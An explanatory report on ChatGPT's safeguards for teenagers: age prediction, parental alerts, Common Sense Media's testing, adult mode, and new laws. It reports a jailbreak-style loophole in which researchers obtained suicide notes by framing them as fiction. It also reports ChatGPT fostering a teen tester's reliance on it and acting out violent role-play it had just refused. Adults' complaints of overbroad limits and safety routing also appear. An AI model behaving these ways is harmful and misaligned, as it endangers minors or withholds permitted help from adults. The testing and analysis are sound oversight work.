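OpenAI does not appear to have published an error rate. The Wall Street Journal reported, in a story on the company's planned adult mode, that the system at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Keegan relays the same figure in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

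Engadget puts the number of teenagers using ChatGPT at around 100 million a week, and 12% of that is 12 million. The number who actually get the adult version may be lower, because the age estimate doesn't matter for teenagers who give their true age, and the model may have improved since.

The 12% figure also covers only minors mistaken for adults. A model that classified everyone as a minor would never make that mistake, so the rate at which it misclassifies adults matters just as much. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were getting stuck with teen restrictions, but complaints alone can't establish how often this happens.

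Catching more minors can mean wrongly flagging more adults. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 of 1,000,000 accounts belong to minors, and OpenAI can choose between two settings. The looser one catches 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults. The stricter one catches 95% of minors but wrongly flags 10% of adults.

| Invented example | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Minors caught | 90,000 | 95,000 |
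| Minors missed | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Adults wrongly flagged | 45,000 | 90,000 |
| Adults' share of flagged accounts | 33% | 49% |

Even with the looser setting, a third of the flagged accounts belong to adults, because adults outnumber minors nine to one. Moving to the stricter setting protects another 5,000 minors but restricts another 45,000 adults.

An adult who is wrongly flagged gets an email and can usually fix the problem with a selfie, while a minor the system misses gets no such email and has little reason to complain. This favours the stricter setting, as long as verification stays easy and people are willing to trust Persona.

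### What a teenager's account gets

When ChatGPT treats a user as a minor, it reduces graphic violence, viral challenges that encourage risky behaviour, material promoting extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. The account also shows no ads. The teenager cannot turn off the setting that limits this content, but a parent with a linked account can.

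ChatGPT is also supposed to behave differently with minors. In December 2025 OpenAI added under-18 principles to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. They are based on four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage support from people offline, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to be open about what to expect. *OpenAI ChatGPT update designed to put teen safety first* (2025) lists subjects that need extra care, including suicide, romantic role-play and requests to keep dangerous behaviour secret. The American Psychological Association commented on an early draft of the principles.

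OpenAI tightened the principles in August 2026. The model should not claim to be conscious, suggest that it has feelings for a teenager or imply that it has a body. It should also refuse first-person sexual or violent role-play, even when nothing graphic happens. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said the model "shouldn't call itself a friend" (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). The change responds to the danger that a teenager may come to rely on the chatbot instead of on people. The Raine family alleges this danger in its lawsuit, and a filter for explicit content would miss it.

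#### Parental controls

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. They work only if a parent and a teenager both agree to link their accounts. The parent can then set quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and manage settings such as memory and the use of chats for training, but can't read the teenager's conversations. The teenager can't change a setting the parent has fixed, but can unlink the accounts at any time.

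Linking also signs the parent up for safety alerts unless they opt out. When OpenAI introduced the controls, it said that its systems would detect a possible danger and a small team of trained reviewers would then look at the case. If the reviewers saw signs of acute distress, OpenAI would contact the parent by email, text message or phone notification. It aims to do so within an hour.

OpenAI presented much of this as a model for the industry in its Teen Safety Blueprint of November 2025, which is separate from the 2026 blueprint on sexual exploitation. The Teen Safety Blueprint urges AI companies to identify teenagers, assume a user is under 18 when in doubt, and give families controls.

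#### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) grouped the safeguards under one name. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, classifiers and features, not a separate app or model. ChatGPT applies them to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI estimates to be under 18. OpenAI vice president Ann O'Leary said it should be safe "even if you don't use parental controls", according to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026).

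Many of the new features concerned schoolwork. Study Mode, which already existed, guides a student with questions and hints instead of giving the answer. ChatGPT now reminds teenagers to use it when they seem to be taking a shortcut, and a parent or teenager can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in Study Mode. OpenAI also promised break reminders, warnings before a teenager uploads a sensitive image, and parental alerts about eating disorders.

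Protections normally end when a user turns 18. A user whose protections end too early can verify their age to keep them, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, but few 16-year-olds are likely to want to do this.

Common Sense Media, which had raised its rating of ChatGPT to "high risk" in October 2025, welcomed the idea of a distinct experience for minors. On launch day, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or give a false age, how many families link their accounts, and how often alerts arrive late or fail. The question about logged-out users is a good one because most age signals come from an account's history.

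### The test of October 2026

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August, and again after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts split about evenly between the two rounds. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 7 October, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and urged OpenAI to keep them off it until the protections work. Some of the reasons for that rating are much stronger than others.

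#### Accounts registered to adults

Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then behaved like young teenagers. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They eventually told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, but the accounts never switched to the teen version.

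In *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI responds that it deliberately relies on several signals and may take up to two weeks to make a prediction. In the meantime, it adds some content protections, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens. The test therefore stopped too early to show whether the accounts would eventually have switched, but it does show that a teenager who lies about their age can spend at least a week without the full protections.

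A single remark about age can be misleading, because people joke, write fiction and ask questions on a child's behalf. But a user who repeatedly says they are 13 surely gives OpenAI reason to doubt that they are an adult, and the company had promised to default to the safer experience when in doubt. It could switch such accounts to that experience at once and let any adults verify their age.

#### Alerts to parents

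To find out what triggers an alert, the Institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Testers posed as teenagers in crisis and talked openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

The longer tests did produce alerts. Before the launch, a 13-year-old's linked account produced two over several weeks and 990 prompts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, another account produced two in 450 prompts, each within an hour of testing on the subject. These alerts came faster, but neither included the time of the conversation, and neither was repeated as the crisis talk continued.

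The Institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history of troubling conversations than on how serious any one conversation is. OpenAI's simpler explanation is that most of the testing happened before the accounts had finished linking. It told the Institute that linking takes about three hours, and updated a help article to say so.

Both explanations fit most of the evidence. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of crisis talk, but their links had also had plenty of time to activate. New accounts that had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alert would distinguish the two explanations. The Institute says there were some, but not how many. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), written for the Institute, says that failures occurred well beyond the activation window. The Institute could strengthen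 its case considerably by publishing the linking time for each account.

Even if OpenAI is right, the delay matters to families. A parent who links accounts because they are worried about tonight may not be covered until tomorrow, and would not have learned this from the help article when the Institute tested.

#### Help in a crisis

Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged 201 of the Institute's 390 mental-health prompts serious enough to call for a crisis resource. Testers sent the same prompts before and after the launch, from linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

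| Share of responses to the 201 prompts that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Gave any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The Institute's main complaint, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, is based on the 74% figure, which was only slightly worse than before. Hotline mentions fell more, but unevenly. They dropped from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, where they matter most, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use.

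OpenAI replied that its own, larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18 users over the period. Both claims could be true, for instance if OpenAI counted how many times a hotline appeared. That total could rise because OpenAI had identified more teenagers or because more of them talked about a crisis, even if ChatGPT showed a hotline in a smaller share of the conversations that warranted one. The Institute avoided this problem by using the same prompts each time, but those prompts may not resemble what teenagers usually write.

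The Institute also can't attribute the decline to ChatGPT for Teens, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. The Institute didn't measure how consistently its testers scored the responses either.

Clinicians nonetheless judged much of the advice sound, and some of it better than before. ChatGPT generally refused to provide methods of self-harm or restrictive diets. Its answers were about half as long as the earlier version's, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade on matched prompts. ChatGPT also rarely asked whether the teenager was safe at that moment, though the earlier version often had.

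#### Role-play, friendship and homework

ChatGPT refused every request for explicitly sexual or romantic role-play, both before and after the launch. This is a clear improvement on April 2025, when journalists found that accounts registered to minors received sexual replies. ChatGPT was less reliable at refusing violent role-play. In one case it said it would not act out a scene with a gun, then acted it out in the next sentence.

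The rules on friendship seem to have had very little effect. When a tester said that friends were worried about how much they talked to ChatGPT, it answered "You don't have to stop talking to me", exactly as it had before the launch. ChatGPT was much better at directing teenagers to an adult when the worrying relationship was with another person.

Study Hours were easy to get around. ChatGPT adds an "@study" tag to each message during those hours, and a student who deletes it gets the ordinary chatbot, which completed every assignment in the test. OpenAI says the flexibility is intentional and that it consulted education experts and teenagers on the design. That is a fair answer about the design, and it fits the help article, which describes Study Hours as choosing how new chats *start*. Quiet hours are meant to block access, so it is harder to excuse that a teenager could get around them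 by changing their device's time zone.

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who says parents will take the launch to mean that the chatbot will tell them if their child is in trouble, won't act like a friend and won't just do the homework. The test supports Torney's worry about the last two expectations better than the first, because the linking delay makes that result harder to interpret.

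#### How far to trust the test

The Institute used posed accounts, all based in the San Francisco area, and did not test voice or images. It also has a stake in the findings. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses funding from industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, and ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) names OpenAI as a funder of Common Sense Media. That funding would, if anything, be a reason to go easy on OpenAI, but Common Sense Media also campaigns for stricter protections, which is a reason to be critical.

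More broadly, OpenAI replied that it welcomes rigorous independent evaluation but does not think this one reflects how the safeguards work in practice. With the August launch, it began publishing a different kind of evidence by adding under-18 evaluations to its system cards, the documents that report how a new model performed in safety tests. These evaluations give the model difficult cases on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content, and score its answers against standards for teenagers.

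Such scores relate to the substance of ChatGPT's answers, where it did fairly well in the Institute's test. They do not measure whether age prediction finds a 13-year-old whose account lists an adult's birth date, or whether an alert reaches a parent. The Institute has asked OpenAI to publish what triggers an alert, how long an alert should take, and how quickly teen protections should activate on an account.

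## How strict should the limits be?

After its October test, Common Sense Media said that ChatGPT should be for adults only until its protections for teenagers work. OpenAI wants to keep its teenage users while it improves the protections. Many adult users, by contrast, complain that ChatGPT keeps applying limits to them that are meant for minors or people in crisis.

### Altman's three principles

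OpenAI's position dates from 16 September 2025, the day Matthew Raine testified to the Senate. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) set out three principles and admitted that they conflict.

The first is privacy. Altman wants the law to protect conversations with an AI in the same way as conversations with a doctor or lawyer. There would be exceptions. For example, a human reviewer may see a threat to someone's life. The second is freedom for adults. Adults should be able to have a flirtatious conversation if they ask for one, or get help with a short story that depicts a suicide, although ChatGPT should not give suicide instructions by default.

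For teenagers, OpenAI puts safety before privacy and freedom. ChatGPT should refuse to flirt with them or to discuss suicide or self-harm, even in creative writing. If a teenager had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities when harm was imminent. This was a change for minors, because three weeks earlier the company had said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police.

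The rule on fiction closes a loophole that researchers had used to get suicide notes from ChatGPT by saying the notes were for a presentation. It also means refusing to help a 17-year-old who wants to write honestly about a friend's death. Altman evidently thinks the added protection justifies such refusals.

He is just as direct about adults' privacy. OpenAI may ask for an ID in some cases or countries, which he calls a "privacy compromise for adults" and "a worthy tradeoff". He doesn't discuss the less visible intrusion of age prediction, which has to examine everyone's behaviour, including the general topics they talk about, to find the minors. This fits poorly with the comparison to a doctor.

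### What adult users object to

In September 2025, subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that ChatGPT was answering some of their more emotional messages with a different, more cautious model. OpenAI said this safety routing applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the model if asked. Users complained that they were paying for one model and getting another. Routing depends on what a person writes, so adults can't avoid it by proving their age.

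The other complaint is about verifying age with a selfie or ID. OpenAI can reply that the check is usually optional and that Persona doesn't keep the images for long. But people have reason to be wary, because in October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had accessed ID photos of about 70,000 users through an outside contractor. Many of those users had sent the photos to prove their age.

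Some adults would gladly accept an age check in exchange for looser limits. One user started a thread on OpenAI's community forum asking the company to "stop sterilizing art" and introduce an age-verified adult mode. The user was alarmed because ChatGPT had said it would never allow explicit content again, but ChatGPT is not a reliable source on OpenAI's plans.

Elgan (2026) makes the opposite objection in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*. Elgan argues that if OpenAI can stop the chatbot from implying that it has feelings for a teenager, it could do the same for adults and chooses not to. This is a good argument about emotional dependence, since most of the people in the lawsuits of November 2025 were adults. It is weaker for fiction and sex, where adults often have good reasons to want what a 14-year-old shouldn't get.

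### Should teenagers be there at all?

Common Sense Media argues for an adults-only ChatGPT on the grounds that parents will rely on the protections. A family that expects an alert may watch less closely than one that doesn't, so an unreliable alert could be worse than none.

OpenAI answers that teenagers would lose a lot. In a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, OpenAI (2026) said that each week nearly nine in ten of ChatGPT's teenage users use it to learn, look something up, practise a skill or get work done. The figure is probably right, but it doesn't show what they mostly use ChatGPT for. It would include a teenager who asks one question about algebra and then spends three hours talking about loneliness.

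In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues more broadly against bans. Ambrose thinks age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans did not work for social media and that lawmakers are now copying them. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

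An adults-only rule would also make age checks more important. Today a 15-year-old who tells the truth gets a version of ChatGPT with some protections. Under a ban, the same teenager would have no access, and so would have a stronger reason to lie and use the adult version without those protections. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to check adults' ages more strictly, and adult users are already complaining about the checks.

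Much then depends on what excluded teenagers would do instead, which nobody seems to have measured. A ban might well protect them if they went back to search engines and friends, but it would backfire if they moved to a chatbot built to act as a romantic partner, which Common Sense Media itself has considered riskier than ChatGPT.

### Adult mode

OpenAI's plan for sexual content rests on the principle that adults should be free to choose, but it is difficult to tell who is an adult. On 14 October 2025, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for "verified adults" from December. Newsom had vetoed a bill on children and chatbots less than a day earlier. *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), from the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, connected the two events and quoted Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author,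 as saying that AI companies "will always choose profits over children's lives".

On the day of Altman's post, OpenAI also introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, eight researchers and clinicians who would advise it on healthy AI use at different ages, though OpenAI would still make the final decisions. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the council's members unanimously opposed adult mode at a meeting in January 2026. They reportedly warned that erotica could deepen users' emotional dependence on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to access adult mode.

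The launch had already slipped by then. In December 2025 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters to expect adult mode in the first quarter of 2026 (Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*). OpenAI wanted to improve age prediction first. In March the company postponed the launch again, and a spokesperson said it wanted to concentrate on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now" (Android Authority, 2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* described the delay as reportedly indefinite.

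The public explanation was about priorities, and OpenAI repeated that it believes in "treating adults like adults". The spokesperson mentioned neither the council nor errors in age prediction, though both may have played a part.

How dangerous adult mode would be for minors depends largely on whether OpenAI requires proof of age or relies on predicting it. Altman promised erotica to verified adults, while Simo tied the launch to age prediction. If a prediction were enough, the reported 12% error rate would mean that some minors could get sexual content as well as miss out on protections. If OpenAI required proof of age from everyone who wanted adult mode, prediction errors would matter much less, but many more adults would have to hand over a selfie or ID. That seems reasonable to ask for a feature that people choose to switch on.

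In September 2026, adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotica, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica (*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026). OpenAI does not appear to have launched adult mode since.

### California

#### One law and one veto

On 13 October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243, the first US state law on companion chatbots. It covers OpenAI as well as smaller companies such as Character.AI, according to *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* (Rowe, 2025). *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) summarises SB 243's requirements. Companies must have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. They must also tell minors that they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks and keep sexually explicit material from them. People injured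 by a violation can sue.

That same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Bauer-Kahan's stricter bill. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared the bill would amount to a ban on minors using the chatbots. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill, which Common Sense Media co-sponsored, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety*.

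#### The ballot measures

OpenAI and Common Sense Media partnered in January 2024 to produce AI guidelines and educational material for families, but after the veto they prepared rival ballot measures. CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit newsroom, reported that OpenAI's measure largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's added new bans on children using certain AI systems. Under both, the measure with more votes would prevail.

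On 9 January 2026 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the measure would have required age assurance, banned advertising aimed at children, given parents more control and stopped chatbots from simulating romance with minors or fostering emotional dependence.

Other advocates disliked the measure. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, said its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. LAist reported another objection, that if voters approved the measure, the legislature would need a two-thirds majority to change it. That is a serious drawback for rules about a product that changes every few months.

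By 12 February OpenAI had decided not to pursue the measure. Fairplay and Encode AI, another advocacy group, welcomed the decision and promised to oppose any bill that copied it. In March, a coalition that included EPIC was still asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure fully.

#### Adam's Law

The legislature took over with SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. The law goes well beyond SB 243 (CalMatters bill tracker, 2026).

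By default, a minor may use a company's companion chatbots for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Push notifications and memory of past conversations are off, though the company may leave memory on for 16- and 17-year-olds if it has effective guardrails. Only a parent can change these settings, and if no parent has linked an account, nobody can. ChatGPT's current parental controls, by contrast, do nothing for a teenager whose parents never link an account.

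OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and the time limit also addresses this weakness. But the limit applies to each company separately, so a teenager who runs out of time on ChatGPT can go to a competitor.

Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest in a child, flattering them excessively or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. OpenAI's under-18 principles already cover much of this, but public prosecutors, and families whose child has suffered actual harm, will be able to sue over violations of the new requirements. Independent auditors must also check each company's compliance, by 2029 for existing chatbots and every two years after that.

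When a company finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the law lets it choose between notifying a linked parent and connecting the child directly to a crisis line. It must notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. These rules are weaker than some coverage suggested, including Lecher (2026), *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which said that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

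OpenAI supported this bill after opposing AB 1064. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes sometimes heated negotiations that also included Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon. A year earlier, OpenAI had argued against state-by-state regulation of AI. *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026) cites a Politico report that Altman tried to speak to the governor about the bill in late August, the same week that OpenAI sent its letter of support. The article also notes a late amendment that narrowed families' right to sue.

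Earlier drafts were tougher in other ways. One would have imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors, and let families seek punitive damages. The official summary of the final version mentions neither. Because so many companies were involved, it is hard to say who secured which change.

OpenAI's letter suggests it might next push for changes to the limits on memory. The company calls memory "integral" to a safe experience for teenagers, because ChatGPT can use it to recognise worrying patterns, and hopes for chances to "improve key provisions" later. The law already exempts information needed for a child's safety, so OpenAI could presumably keep its safety summaries. By default, though, the chatbot would no longer remember other personal details about younger teenagers.

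### Congress

The GUARD Act, which Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, is stricter. It would ban AI companions for everyone under 18 and require chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. According to Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026), companies would also face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to harm themselves.

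All chatbots would also have to verify users' ages, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Adults who now use ChatGPT without showing a document might then have to show one. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's wording too broad. The bill's effect on ChatGPT would depend largely on whether a general assistant that people also confide in counts as a companion.

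The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026, sending it to the full Senate. The House passed its own package on children's online safety on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August another Senate committee advanced four proposals, some of them on chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Any bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

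### Britain and Australia

Ofcom, the British regulator, explained in November 2024 that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot if it searches the web or lets users share generated content with one another. ChatGPT can search the web, so at least part of it falls under the act. Since July 2025, services that children are likely to use have had to assess the risks and protect children from pornography and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The act did not cover private conversations with a chatbot that doesn't search the web, and in February 2026 the government said it would bring all chatbots under the act's rules on illegal content.

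Australia addressed chatbots more directly, through industry codes that its eSafety Commissioner registered in September 2025. The codes took effect for AI chatbots on 9 March 2026. They require companies to keep chatbots from giving minors sexually explicit material or content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and to check ages where a service allows such material. Fines can reach A$49.5 million. OpenAI would need a dependable age check before offering adult mode there.

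### What other companies do

ChatGPT's closest competitors have adopted quite different rules. The entries for Character.AI, Meta and Google describe policies the companies announced between 2025 and early 2026.

| Company | Are minors admitted? | How is age established? | What is blocked for minors? | What do parents see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes, from 13 | Stated age and age prediction; selfie or ID to correct mistakes | Sexual, romantic and violent role-play; content promoting self-harm or extreme dieting | Alerts about serious danger, but no conversations |
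| Character.AI | Not to open-ended chat, since November 2025 | Stated age, its own age model and outside checks | All open-ended chat; teenagers can still make stories and videos | A weekly summary of time spent |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes, from 13, but not to its AI characters since January 2026 | Stated age and age estimation | AI characters; content beyond roughly a PG-13 film | General topics, but no full conversations |
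| Google (Gemini) | Yes, including under-13s whose parents set up access | Account birth date, with age estimation in some countries | Sexual content and advice on illegal or age-restricted substances, among others | A notice when a younger child first uses it; parents can switch it off |

Character.AI has come closest to what Common Sense Media wants from OpenAI. Doing so meant giving up less use for schoolwork, because people mostly use its chatbots for entertainment and companionship. Google has gone the other way by admitting younger children. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that Google has also helped draft state rules on chatbots while pushing for loopholes.

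Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, doesn't admit minors. An adults-only company is still subject to the age-assurance section of Adam's Law and has to publish a description of how it complies, so Forlini slightly overstates the effect of Anthropic's policy in writing that it freed the company from having to follow the law.
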